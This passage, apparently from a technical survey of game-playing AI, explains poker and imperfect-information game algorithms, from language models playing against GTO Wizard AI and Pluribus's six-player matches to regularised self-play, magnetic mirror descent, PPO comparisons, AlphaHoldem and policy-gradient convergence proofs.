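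Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited hands about 2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as a king and queen with "complete air" (a worthless hand) when it held a seven and a four and had three of a kind.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) reduced the losses by giving the language models expert advice. The program analyses the cards and betting with fixed rules, selects relevant guidance from a library written by experienced players, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. The language model then makes the final decision. The table gives luck-adjusted results against GTO Wizard AI in bb/100.

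| Model | Date of plain-prompt score | Plain prompt | With PokerSkill, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | March 2026 | −16.0 ± 3.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |

The advice cut the losses by roughly half or more. No solver runs during play, but the library's writers had studied solver strategies, and its tables for the first betting round list how often to take each action with each hand. The improved scores therefore measure the library as well as the models. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model has yet won against the program. The published scores only cover models up to May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

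Li and colleagues describe their agents as outperforming Slumbot because they lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did in 2022. This comparison through a common opponent does not show that the agents would beat Slumbot or that they are hard to exploit.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. The first is an action that equilibrium play would never take, which loses money against a near-equilibrium opponent even if that opponent never adapts. The second is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely, which loses nothing until an opponent notices and adapts, as with the nit in Kuhn poker.

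A program's loss rate against GTO Wizard AI is therefore only a lower bound on its exploitability, as loss rates against Cepheus were for earlier limit programs. GPT-5.5's score with PokerSkill suggests that a best response would win at least about 57 mbb/hand from it, and possibly many times more.

Provost and colleagues found that the language models they tested seem to look for the best action with the hand they hold, without considering the other hands they might hold. The models rarely mix their actions as equilibrium play requires. For example, when GPT-5.3 faced a raise before the flop, it raised again only with the very best hands, so an opponent who noticed this could fold.

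Comparing a model's probabilities directly with a solver's would reveal such errors. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (August 2026), Wang, Beardsell and colleagues made this comparison for decisions after the flop. They turned solver strategies into short written rules and gave these to language models in eight configurations. The average distance between the models' probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and their agreement on the most likely action rose from 57% to 76%.

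## Pluribus and the limits of equilibrium as a target, 2019 to 2026

In heads-up poker with alternating seats, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. With a third player, that guarantee no longer holds, and the efficient methods for finding an equilibrium no longer work. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, using algorithms that researchers had proved sound only for two players.

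### Equilibria that do not fit together

Suppose three players secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player wins 2 chips and the others lose 1 each. If all three match, nobody wins or loses anything. Every outcome with an odd one out is an equilibrium, because a loser who switches only makes the other loser win.

Each player prefers the equilibria in which they win. Suppose each of the three players follows an equilibrium in which they choose tails and the other two choose heads. All three then choose tails, which is not an equilibrium because any one of them could win 2 chips by switching to heads. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who follow different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium.

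Everyone tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, and each player then averages zero. But if one opponent always chooses heads and the other always chooses tails, the coin-tosser matches one of them in every round and loses a chip. These three strategies form another equilibrium, even if the opponents never planned it, so tossing a coin is worth 0 in one equilibrium and −1 in another.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem using the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player independently chooses an equilibrium and plays their part in it, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

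Low regret no longer guarantees equilibrium either. Suppose that in the coin game players 1 and 2 always match, choosing heads in two thirds of the rounds, and player 3 always differs. Players 1 and 2 lose every round, but neither would have done better by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, so nobody has any regret. If the players instead draw independently from their average strategies, player 3, who chooses tails two thirds of the time, earns an average of 2/9 of a chip but could earn 4/9 by always choosing tails. With more than two players, CFR still drives average regret to zero, but its average strategies need not approach an equilibrium.

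### PPAD-hardness

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) showed in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that this problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD.

A typical PPAD problem is like finding the end of a path through a maze of one-way corridors, in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. A walker starts in a room with no way in. The walk can't return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra way in, so it must end somewhere. But a short description can define a maze with exponentially many rooms, and nobody knows a method that always finds an end quickly. Any such maze can be turned into a game whose equilibria reveal an end, so a fast method for finding equilibria would solve every PPAD problem quickly.

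This hardness already holds for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because we can turn any two-player game into one by adding a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total.

Even approximate equilibria are hard to compute. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that, for some fixed error, finding one in a game with $n$ actions per player takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which matches the best known algorithm. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this to every fixed error below 1 in games with payoffs from 0 to 1, if there are enough players. An error of 1 is trivial because any strategies achieve it.

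Both results assume that the maze problem takes nearly exponential time, a conjecture called PPAD-ETH. It is related to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its definition already allows for savings that small. PPAD-hardness does not depend on either conjecture.

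The refutation of ETH did remove the support for one result about equilibria. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, had used ETH to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps. The bound may still be true, since refuting an assumption does not refute its consequences, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recovered many ETH-based bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, from an older and weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute.

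### How Pluribus worked

Brown and Sandholm did not aim for an equilibrium in six-player poker. Their goal was a program that consistently beat people, including top professionals.

Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, starting from random play. The early iterations used linear CFR, and 95% of iterations skipped actions with very negative regret. The abstraction allowed between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Renting that server time would have cost about $144. DeepStack's training used far more computing.

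Pluribus played from the blueprint in the first betting round, unless an opponent's bet was far from any size in the blueprint. In later rounds it searched with Modicum's depth-limited method. It used the same four kinds of continuation as Modicum's later searches, but every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, could choose among them. The search worked out a strategy for every hand Pluribus might hold before the program acted on its real cards. It grouped similar hands only when looking ahead to later rounds.

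Like unsafe solving, each search assumed that all the players had followed Pluribus's strategy up to that point, so it had no safety guarantee even with two players. Pluribus ran on two processors and took between 1 and 33 seconds per search.

### The six-player matches

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents from 2017. The professionals played under fixed aliases, so they could track each other's habits and the program's. In another experiment, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no access to their opponents' identities, so they could not collude against the human.

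Facebook AI (2019) also reported a match that finished too late for the *Science* paper, against Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player. The table gives results after using AIVAT to adjust for luck. In the matches against five copies of Pluribus, the margin is the amount the human lost.

| Opponents | Hands | Margin for Pluribus (mbb/hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
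| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

For the main experiment, Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.028, while Facebook AI gives 0.021. The paper used a one-tailed test, which tested only whether Pluribus was better than break-even. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus, which won by almost four standard errors. The combined result against Elias and Ferguson, 32 mbb/hand with a standard error of 15, also suggests that Pluribus was better than break-even. Loeliger's loss was too small to distinguish from breaking even.

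*Playing the Player* (2025) points out that without the AIVAT adjustment, Pluribus finished the trial with a net loss. This is weak evidence against the program. Facebook AI estimated that AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed about tenfold, which implies a standard error of roughly 80 mbb/hand for the raw score. A player with a true win rate of 48 mbb/hand would often finish with a loss.

The matches show that self-play and search can produce very strong play without a convergence guarantee, but not that Pluribus was close to an equilibrium. Nobody measured how much a best response would win against it. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness they could exploit.

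Six-player hold'em may also suit two-player methods better than its name implies. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes that a large share of hands come down to two players after the first betting round, so it is unclear how well such programs would play if everyone stayed in. Players also have little chance to communicate or collude, and Facebook AI acknowledged that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games.

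### Diplomacy

Cooperation matters much more in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts it, language and trust are part of the strategy. In 2021, researchers at Facebook used only self-play to train a program for the version without conversation. It learned conventions that did not fit those of programs trained on human games, and it did poorly when it played among them. Researchers therefore trained later programs on human games and penalized them for straying too far from human play. One of these programs, Cicero, also negotiated in English, and in 2022 it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league.

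### Computing equilibria for three players

Exact methods still work only on very small multiplayer games. The usual test is three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards and one round of betting. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that researchers had already derived an infinite family of its equilibria by hand. CFR had also found strategies from which no player could gain more than 0.0045 by deviating, although it was not guaranteed to do so. An improved exact solver solves the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but did not finish the five-card game in eight hours.

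In June 2026 Ganzfried tried an approximate method, projected exploitability descent, on the games with five and six cards. In the six-card game each player has only 24 information sets and 48 action sequences. The method starts with a realisation plan for each player and uses a linear program to compute each player's best response. It then moves the plans a small step in a direction that reduces the players' total possible gain from switching to their best responses, replaces each plan with the nearest valid one, and repeats. This total is not convex, so the method may get stuck away from an equilibrium.

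With five cards, the new method reduced the largest gain available to any player to 0.0016 after 20,000 iterations. Minimising the largest gain directly only reduced it to 0.0236, because that function has more sharp corners. CFR did very well for several hundred iterations and then got worse. With six cards, both CFR and fictitious play beat the new method throughout.

The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then refining its best strategies with the new method, which brought the largest gain from deviating below 0.0001. The sequence form of three-player Leduc poker is already too large to fit in memory.

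### Winning more from weak opponents

Even with two players, equilibrium play does not win as much as possible from weak opponents, such as the nit in Kuhn poker. A best response to these opponents wins more but is itself easy to exploit.

In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. They modified the game so that the opponent follows a known strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible. Solving this game gives a counter-strategy, and a larger $p$ means more trust in the model of the opponent. In heads-up hold'em, their counter-strategies still profited from an opponent's suspected habit and were much less exploitable than best responses.

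The calculation is short for a player in the second seat of Kuhn poker who suspects that the opponent is a nit. Results are in chips per hand:

| Probability of a nit | Bluff with the jack after a pass | Call a bet with the queen | Result against the nit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | always | 1/3 of the time | +0.28 | −0.17 |
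| Above 3/4 | always | never | +0.33 | −0.33 |

Bluffing with every jack earns most of the available profit. Never calling with the queen adds only 0.06 against the nit and lowers the worst-case result by 0.17, so it is worthwhile only when the player is confident about the opponent.

Staying at equilibrium protects a player whose model of an opponent may be wrong, or whose opponent may change. Brown and Sandholm add that, outside small games, existing methods for learning an opponent's weaknesses needed too many hands to compete with people. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents. *Playing the Player* argues for exploiting the habits of common types of player and the biases of the whole player pool. This suits someone who mostly faces weak opponents, but it gives up the guarantee that makes equilibrium attractive against unknown or adapting ones.

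Some equilibria also win more from mistakes than others. In Kuhn poker, suppose player 2 plays perfectly except for calling opening bets with the jack. With the α = 0 equilibrium, player 1 never opens with a bet and gains nothing from this mistake. With α = 1/3, player 1 always bets the king and gains an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand on average.

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) found that differences between equilibria matter most when opponents enter parts of the game that equilibrium play does not reach, but are modest even then. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) steered training towards a chosen equilibrium and found that this changed results only against opponents who were not playing an equilibrium.

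### Playing well after a mistake

Koller and Pfeffer noticed in Gala's solutions that an equilibrium strategy can also respond badly to a mistake that an opponent would never make in equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can either end a game without losing any chips or let player 2 take 1 chip or 10. Player 1 should end it. Since player 2 then never gets to move, a plan to take only 1 chip is still part of an equilibrium, and its exploitability is zero. But if player 1 mistakenly lets the game continue, player 2 wins 9 fewer chips than they could have.

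CFR can leave such plans in place because, once the opponent stops making a mistake, the counterfactual regrets that follow the mistake get no weight, so the program stops learning how to respond to it.

The economist Reinhard Selten's remedy was to assume that players' hands tremble, so that every action at every information set has at least a small probability ε. Player 2 then has a reason to plan to take 10. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these perturbed games as ε shrinks to zero. Kubíček and colleagues used a similar small probability to improve subgame solving.

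A fixed ε forces a trade-off between accuracy and speed. A large value trains the program more on responding to mistakes but moves the solution away from an equilibrium of the original game. In *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead adjust ε during training, according to how close the strategies are to equilibrium at individual information sets. Their version of CFR converges in its last iterate, so it does not need to store an average strategy. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier methods at finding both ordinary and perfect equilibria.

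In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) adapted CFR to a different refinement, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies what each player believes about the hidden history at every information set, including those that play never reaches, and requires players to choose the best action given those beliefs. They proved that their algorithm works for two-player zero-sum games. They also used it in a version of PSRO that builds a game tree from simulations, where it produced better models of the game than ordinary equilibria did.

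In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy that responds poorly to a mistake misses extra winnings but remains safe. In the example, Player 2 still gains a chip. Equilibrium refinements recover some of those winnings, but they assume that mistakes are rare and random. A player with a habit, like the nit, makes the same choice every time, and exploiting that habit still requires a model of the player.

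## Regularised self-play and policy gradients, 2021 to 2026

In fictitious play and CFR, the average of all past strategies approaches an equilibrium, but the latest strategy may never settle. Neural network versions such as NFSP, Deep CFR and DREAM need extra networks to represent that average. Around 2020, researchers began to develop learning rules whose latest strategy, or last iterate, approaches an equilibrium in these games. These rules add regularisation, a change small enough that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms could use it too.

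### Why self-play cycles

In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the choices match and loses a point otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

Suppose both players learn by multiplying the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta q(a)}$ at each step, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $q(a)$ is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy, and $\eta$ is the step size. Let $\eta = 1/2$, and suppose player 1 starts by playing heads 80% of the time and player 2 starts by playing heads 50% of the time.

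Player 2 wants the choices to differ, so player 2 lowers the probability of heads to 35% on the first step and 23% on the second. Heads now loses for player 1, whose probability of heads falls below 50% on the fourth step. Player 2 then has a reason to return to heads, and the players keep adjusting to each other. The table shows each player's probability of heads. Exploitability is the average of the two players' possible gains from switching to a best response.

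| Step | No penalty: players 1 and 2 | Exploitability | With penalty: players 1 and 2 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 50% | 0.30 | 80%, 50% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 47%, 12% | 0.41 | 47%, 31% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 7%, 50% | 0.43 | 38%, 55% | 0.17 |
| 12 | 33%, 96% | 0.63 | 55%, 56% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 95%, 89% | 0.84 | 53%, 46% | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the strategies spiral outwards. Their averages over the whole run are 47% and 57% heads, with an exploitability of only 0.11, but a program that kept its latest strategy would end up with a worse one than it started with.

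Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not stop the circling. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved this for game trees, for a family of learning rules that includes the one above, in the limit of infinitely small steps. If the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, the players' strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began. This happens because the rules preserve volume, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point, and because the paths stay within bounds.

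### A penalty for leaving a reference strategy

The remedy is to charge players for straying from a reference strategy $\rho$. If the players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ with strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, player 1's payoff becomes

$$r(a_1,a_2) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_1(a_1)}{\rho_1(a_1)} + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_2(a_2)}{\rho_2(a_2)}.$$

Player 1 pays for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and receives what player 2 pays for the same thing, so the game remains zero-sum. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, a player pays $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

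$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Perolat and colleagues tracked the divergence between the modified game's equilibrium and the current strategies. In matching pennies without a penalty and with infinitely small steps, this divergence stays constant, so the strategies cycle. With the penalty, it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. To guarantee this rate on a game tree, the penalty at each history has to be divided by the probability that chance and the opponents make the moves leading to it. This division makes the penalty hard to estimate from sampled games. Without the division, convergence is still exponential in two-player zero-sum games, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

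The right-hand side of the table uses $\alpha = 1/2$ and a reference of 50% heads. The players converge to the original game's equilibrium because the reference is already that equilibrium. Usually the penalty shifts the equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies that pays player 1 one point for two heads, two points for two tails and nothing otherwise. Both players should then choose heads two thirds of the time. With a 50% reference and $\alpha = 1$, the modified equilibrium has player 1 choosing heads 48% of the time and player 2 64%, with an exploitability of 0.12 in the original game. With $\alpha = 0.1$, player 1 chooses heads 64% of the time and player 2 69%, and the exploitability is 0.02.

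A program can remove the remaining error by weakening the penalty gradually. It can also keep the penalty and move the reference.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

The second approach repeats three steps:

1. Add the penalty to the payoffs, using the current reference strategy.
2. Let the players learn in this modified game until their strategies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting strategies the new reference, and return to step 1.

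Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, named this procedure regularised Nash dynamics and used it to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. They illustrate it on matching pennies with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a deliberately poor first reference, in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. Solving the modified game repeatedly gives:

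| Round | Player 1, heads | Player 2, heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.005 |

The penalty is just as strong in the fourth round as in the first, but it does less damage because the reference is now close to equilibrium. In general, if $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium of the original game and $\pi_k$ the reference after round $k$, then, adding up over the players,

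$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_k) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{k-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi_{k-1}).$$

Each round therefore brings the reference closer to equilibrium unless it has stopped moving.

The 2020 paper proves convergence only for games in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, and conjectures that the result holds more widely. The proof doesn't cover even Kuhn poker, where no equilibrium strategy calls with the jack.

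They also tested both ways of removing the error, using neural networks on Leduc poker. Weakening the penalty from 1 to 0.05 gave a NashConv of 0.10, slightly better than NFSP's 0.12, but training could diverge if the final penalty was too weak. Moving the reference every 75,000 steps worked even with a very strong penalty, so $\alpha$ needs less careful tuning.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Regularised Nash dynamics has a learning process inside a loop. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the penalty into a single update, which they call magnetic mirror descent (MMD):

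$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with high expected payoffs. The second pulls the strategy towards the reference $\rho$, which they call the magnet. The third keeps the new strategy close to the previous one, and a larger $\eta$ allows a bigger step. The solution has a simple formula:

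$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \Big(\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the rule that spiralled outwards in matching pennies. The penalised columns of that table use this formula with $\alpha = \eta = 1/2$.

Sokota and colleagues proved that if the step size $\eta$ is at most $\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, the bound on the distance to the modified equilibrium is multiplied by $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ at each step. With payoffs of at most 1 and $\alpha = 1/2$, the bound falls by up to 20% per step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the largest permitted step size is 0.1 and the bound falls by only about 1% per step, so a more accurate target takes much longer to reach.

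With a uniform magnet, the target is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The theorem covers matrix games and game trees, but on trees it requires players to update realisation plans in the sequence form.

In reinforcement learning, it is easier to apply the update separately at each information set, using ordinary action values. An action value is the average payoff from taking an action at an information set, given that play has reached it. Counterfactual values are harder to estimate from single games because they require the large corrections that caused problems in outcome sampling. The theorem does not cover updates with action values, but these updates converged in all four test games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker.

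In this form, convergence to a Nash equilibrium was also observed but not proved. When the penalty weakened over time or the magnet trailed behind the current strategy, the last iterate did as well as CFR's average or better, though CFR+ remained ahead. In Leduc poker, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in under 1,000 iterations, while the best result from the 2020 method took 200,000.

### Seven algorithms and 7,000 training runs

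A policy-gradient method plays games with its current network, estimates how much better or worse each action did than expected, and changes the network to make the better actions more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, is the most widely used. To limit each update, PPO stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than about 20% from its old value. Programmers often add a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which pulls the policy towards giving every action equal probability, much like a uniform magnet.

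PPO therefore does roughly the same three things as MMD. Rudolph and colleagues hypothesised that generic policy-gradient methods, when properly tuned, do at least as well in two-player zero-sum games as deep learning methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. Many researchers had assumed that these specialised methods were necessary, and their papers usually included PPO as a weak baseline.

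Testing this required games larger than Leduc poker but still small enough for exact exploitability. The researchers wrote fast best-response programs for five:

| Game | States | Information sets | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 board | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
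| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In the dark and phantom games, they cannot see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose again or, in the abrupt versions, loses the turn. The programs use the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than these game trees, and calculate the payoff matrix as needed. An exact evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

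The comparison included NFSP for fictitious play, PSRO for double oracle, ESCHER for CFR, and regularised Nash dynamics. The three generic methods were PPO, the related phasic policy gradient (PPG), and MMD implemented as a small modification of PPO. For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three runs of each, then gave the best five combinations ten fresh runs. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each of 10 million steps, took over 345,000 processor-hours. All the algorithms used networks of the same size.

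None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones, PPO, PPG and MMD, which performed about equally. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. So was PSRO, except in occasional runs that found an equilibrium in Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics matched the generic methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

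Low default entropy bonuses help to explain PPO's earlier failures. The best average results came with bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01.

This also complicates the claim that the algorithms were tuned equally. Each had the same number of trials, and for most parameters the random settings ranged from one-eighth of the default to eight times the default. But the researchers started the generic methods from the entropy bonus that Sokota and colleagues had found to work, while most other settings started from the defaults in existing code. The researchers also tested PSRO with up to 20 times as much training for each new policy, and it did worse.

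Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved the hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, only one method represented each specialised family, and all the methods were still improving after 10 million steps. Limit hold'em has about 500,000 times as many information sets as the largest of the five games, even after equivalent suits are merged.

The comparison also covers only model-free methods, which learn from sampled games without using the rules to look ahead, and it does not include search during play. Tabular methods remain far more accurate when the table fits in memory. In abrupt Dark Hex, discounted CFR reached an exploitability of 0.001 after 512 iterations, while MMD, after 10 million steps, lost about 0.2 per game to an opponent trained to beat it.

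Kubicek and colleagues later combined the two by continuing policy-gradient training during play, on the rest of the game. A small temporary network makes the opponent's choice in the re-solving gadget, so the program never has to build the subgame explicitly. In small games this made weak blueprints much less exploitable, but it slightly worsened the strongest ones in Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel. In a large version of Battleship, programs that trained during play won over 80% of games against programs that did not.

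They also proved that a fixed magnet limits how exploitable further training can make the strategy. If the magnet's exploitability is $\varepsilon$ and the program solves the whole penalised game, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most $\varepsilon + L\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\alpha}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ this is 0.21, so the guarantee is loose even for a good starting strategy.

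### AlphaHoldem

Policy gradients had already produced a strong poker program. In 2022, Zhao, Yan and colleagues used a modified form of PPO to train *AlphaHoldem*, a network that plays heads-up no-limit hold'em. The network receives the cards and the full betting history without card abstraction and chooses among nine betting options. Training took three days on one server with eight GPUs, and each decision takes about three milliseconds.

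Two of their changes deal with poker's large swings. PPO's usual limit does not apply when an action turned out badly but has become much more likely since the program sampled it, so they capped the size of these updates. They also limited the results used in training to a range set by the chips each player had put in. To keep the opponents varied, they trained the program against a pool of its best earlier versions instead of only its latest version.

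The AlphaHoldem paper reports that the program beat Slumbot by 112 mbb/hand and DeepStack by 17 mbb/hand in head-to-head play over 200,000 hands in total, and that both margins were statistically significant. The margin over DeepStack is small for a match of this length, since VRPO's result against Slumbot still had a margin of error of 19 mbb/hand after a million hands. Neither result shows how close AlphaHoldem comes to equilibrium.

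### Noise from future actions

To decide whether an action was good, PPO estimates its advantage, which is how much more it earns than the player's average from that position. A second network, the critic, predicts the value $V(s)$ of each position $s$. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the changes in predicted value over the rest of the game, giving less weight to later ones:

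$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big(r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big),$$

where $r$ is any payoff received at that step and $\lambda$ is usually about 0.95.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* identifies a source of noise in this sum that remains even with a perfect critic. Suppose player 1 chooses heads in matching pennies and player 2 then chooses by tossing a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally good for player 1, so the true advantage is zero. A perfect critic predicts a value of zero both before and after player 1's choice. But the coin toss then makes the result +1 or −1, so with $\lambda = 1$ the advantage estimate is always off by 1.

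Random choices in single-player problems are mainly for exploration and become rarer as training goes on, but in games with hidden information equilibrium play is itself random, so the noise stays. If player 2 could see player 1's choice, it would always choose tails, and a perfect critic would predict the loss exactly.

The proposed remedy, Q-boosting, uses a critic that predicts the value of every action, $Q(s,a)$. The critic predicts a value to player 1 of +1 if player 2 plays heads and −1 if player 2 plays tails, so either outcome matches its prediction and the estimated advantage is exactly zero. Like DREAM's baseline, the critic can use both players' hidden information during training.

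VRPO is PPO with this estimator. In Liar's Dice, abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG, with about 5% more computation. These baselines performed better than they had in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. VRPO also beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game.

The estimator has to average over every legal action, so games with many actions need adapting first. In Dou Dizhu, splitting each play into smaller choices cut the maximum number of options at any decision from 27,472 to 35. As with PPO, nobody has proved that VRPO converges when it uses neural networks.

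### Convergence proofs for policy gradients

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach a regularised equilibrium through self-play in game trees with hidden information. Best-iterate convergence means that at least one of the strategies produced during training is close to the target, though not necessarily the last one.

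*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) proved that the last iterates of three regularised policy-gradient methods reach an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. One of these methods, natural policy gradient, is closely related to PPO.

With the opponent fixed, a behaviour strategy that reaches all the player's information sets and that no small change improves is the best one available. This is because the payoff in the sequence form is linear in the realisation weights, and each such behaviour strategy corresponds to exactly one set of weights. The payoff is not a concave function of the behaviour probabilities, which might otherwise let a gradient method stop at a strategy that only a large change would improve.

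The proof requires the players to take turns, with one learning faster than the other, so that the faster player stays close to a best response. The players must also explore. Before each game, with some small probability γ, a player picks one of their information sets at random and takes the actions that lead there. Every action must also keep a minimum probability. With ten million information sets and γ = 0.1, the guaranteed chance of heading for any particular one is one in a hundred million. The bound on training time grows with the inverse of that chance, so it gives no practical estimate for games of this size.

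The theorems apply to strategies with separate parameters for every information set, not to neural networks. In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Dark Hex, variants of the natural policy-gradient method compared well with CFR and MMD.

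## Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io, 2021 to 2026

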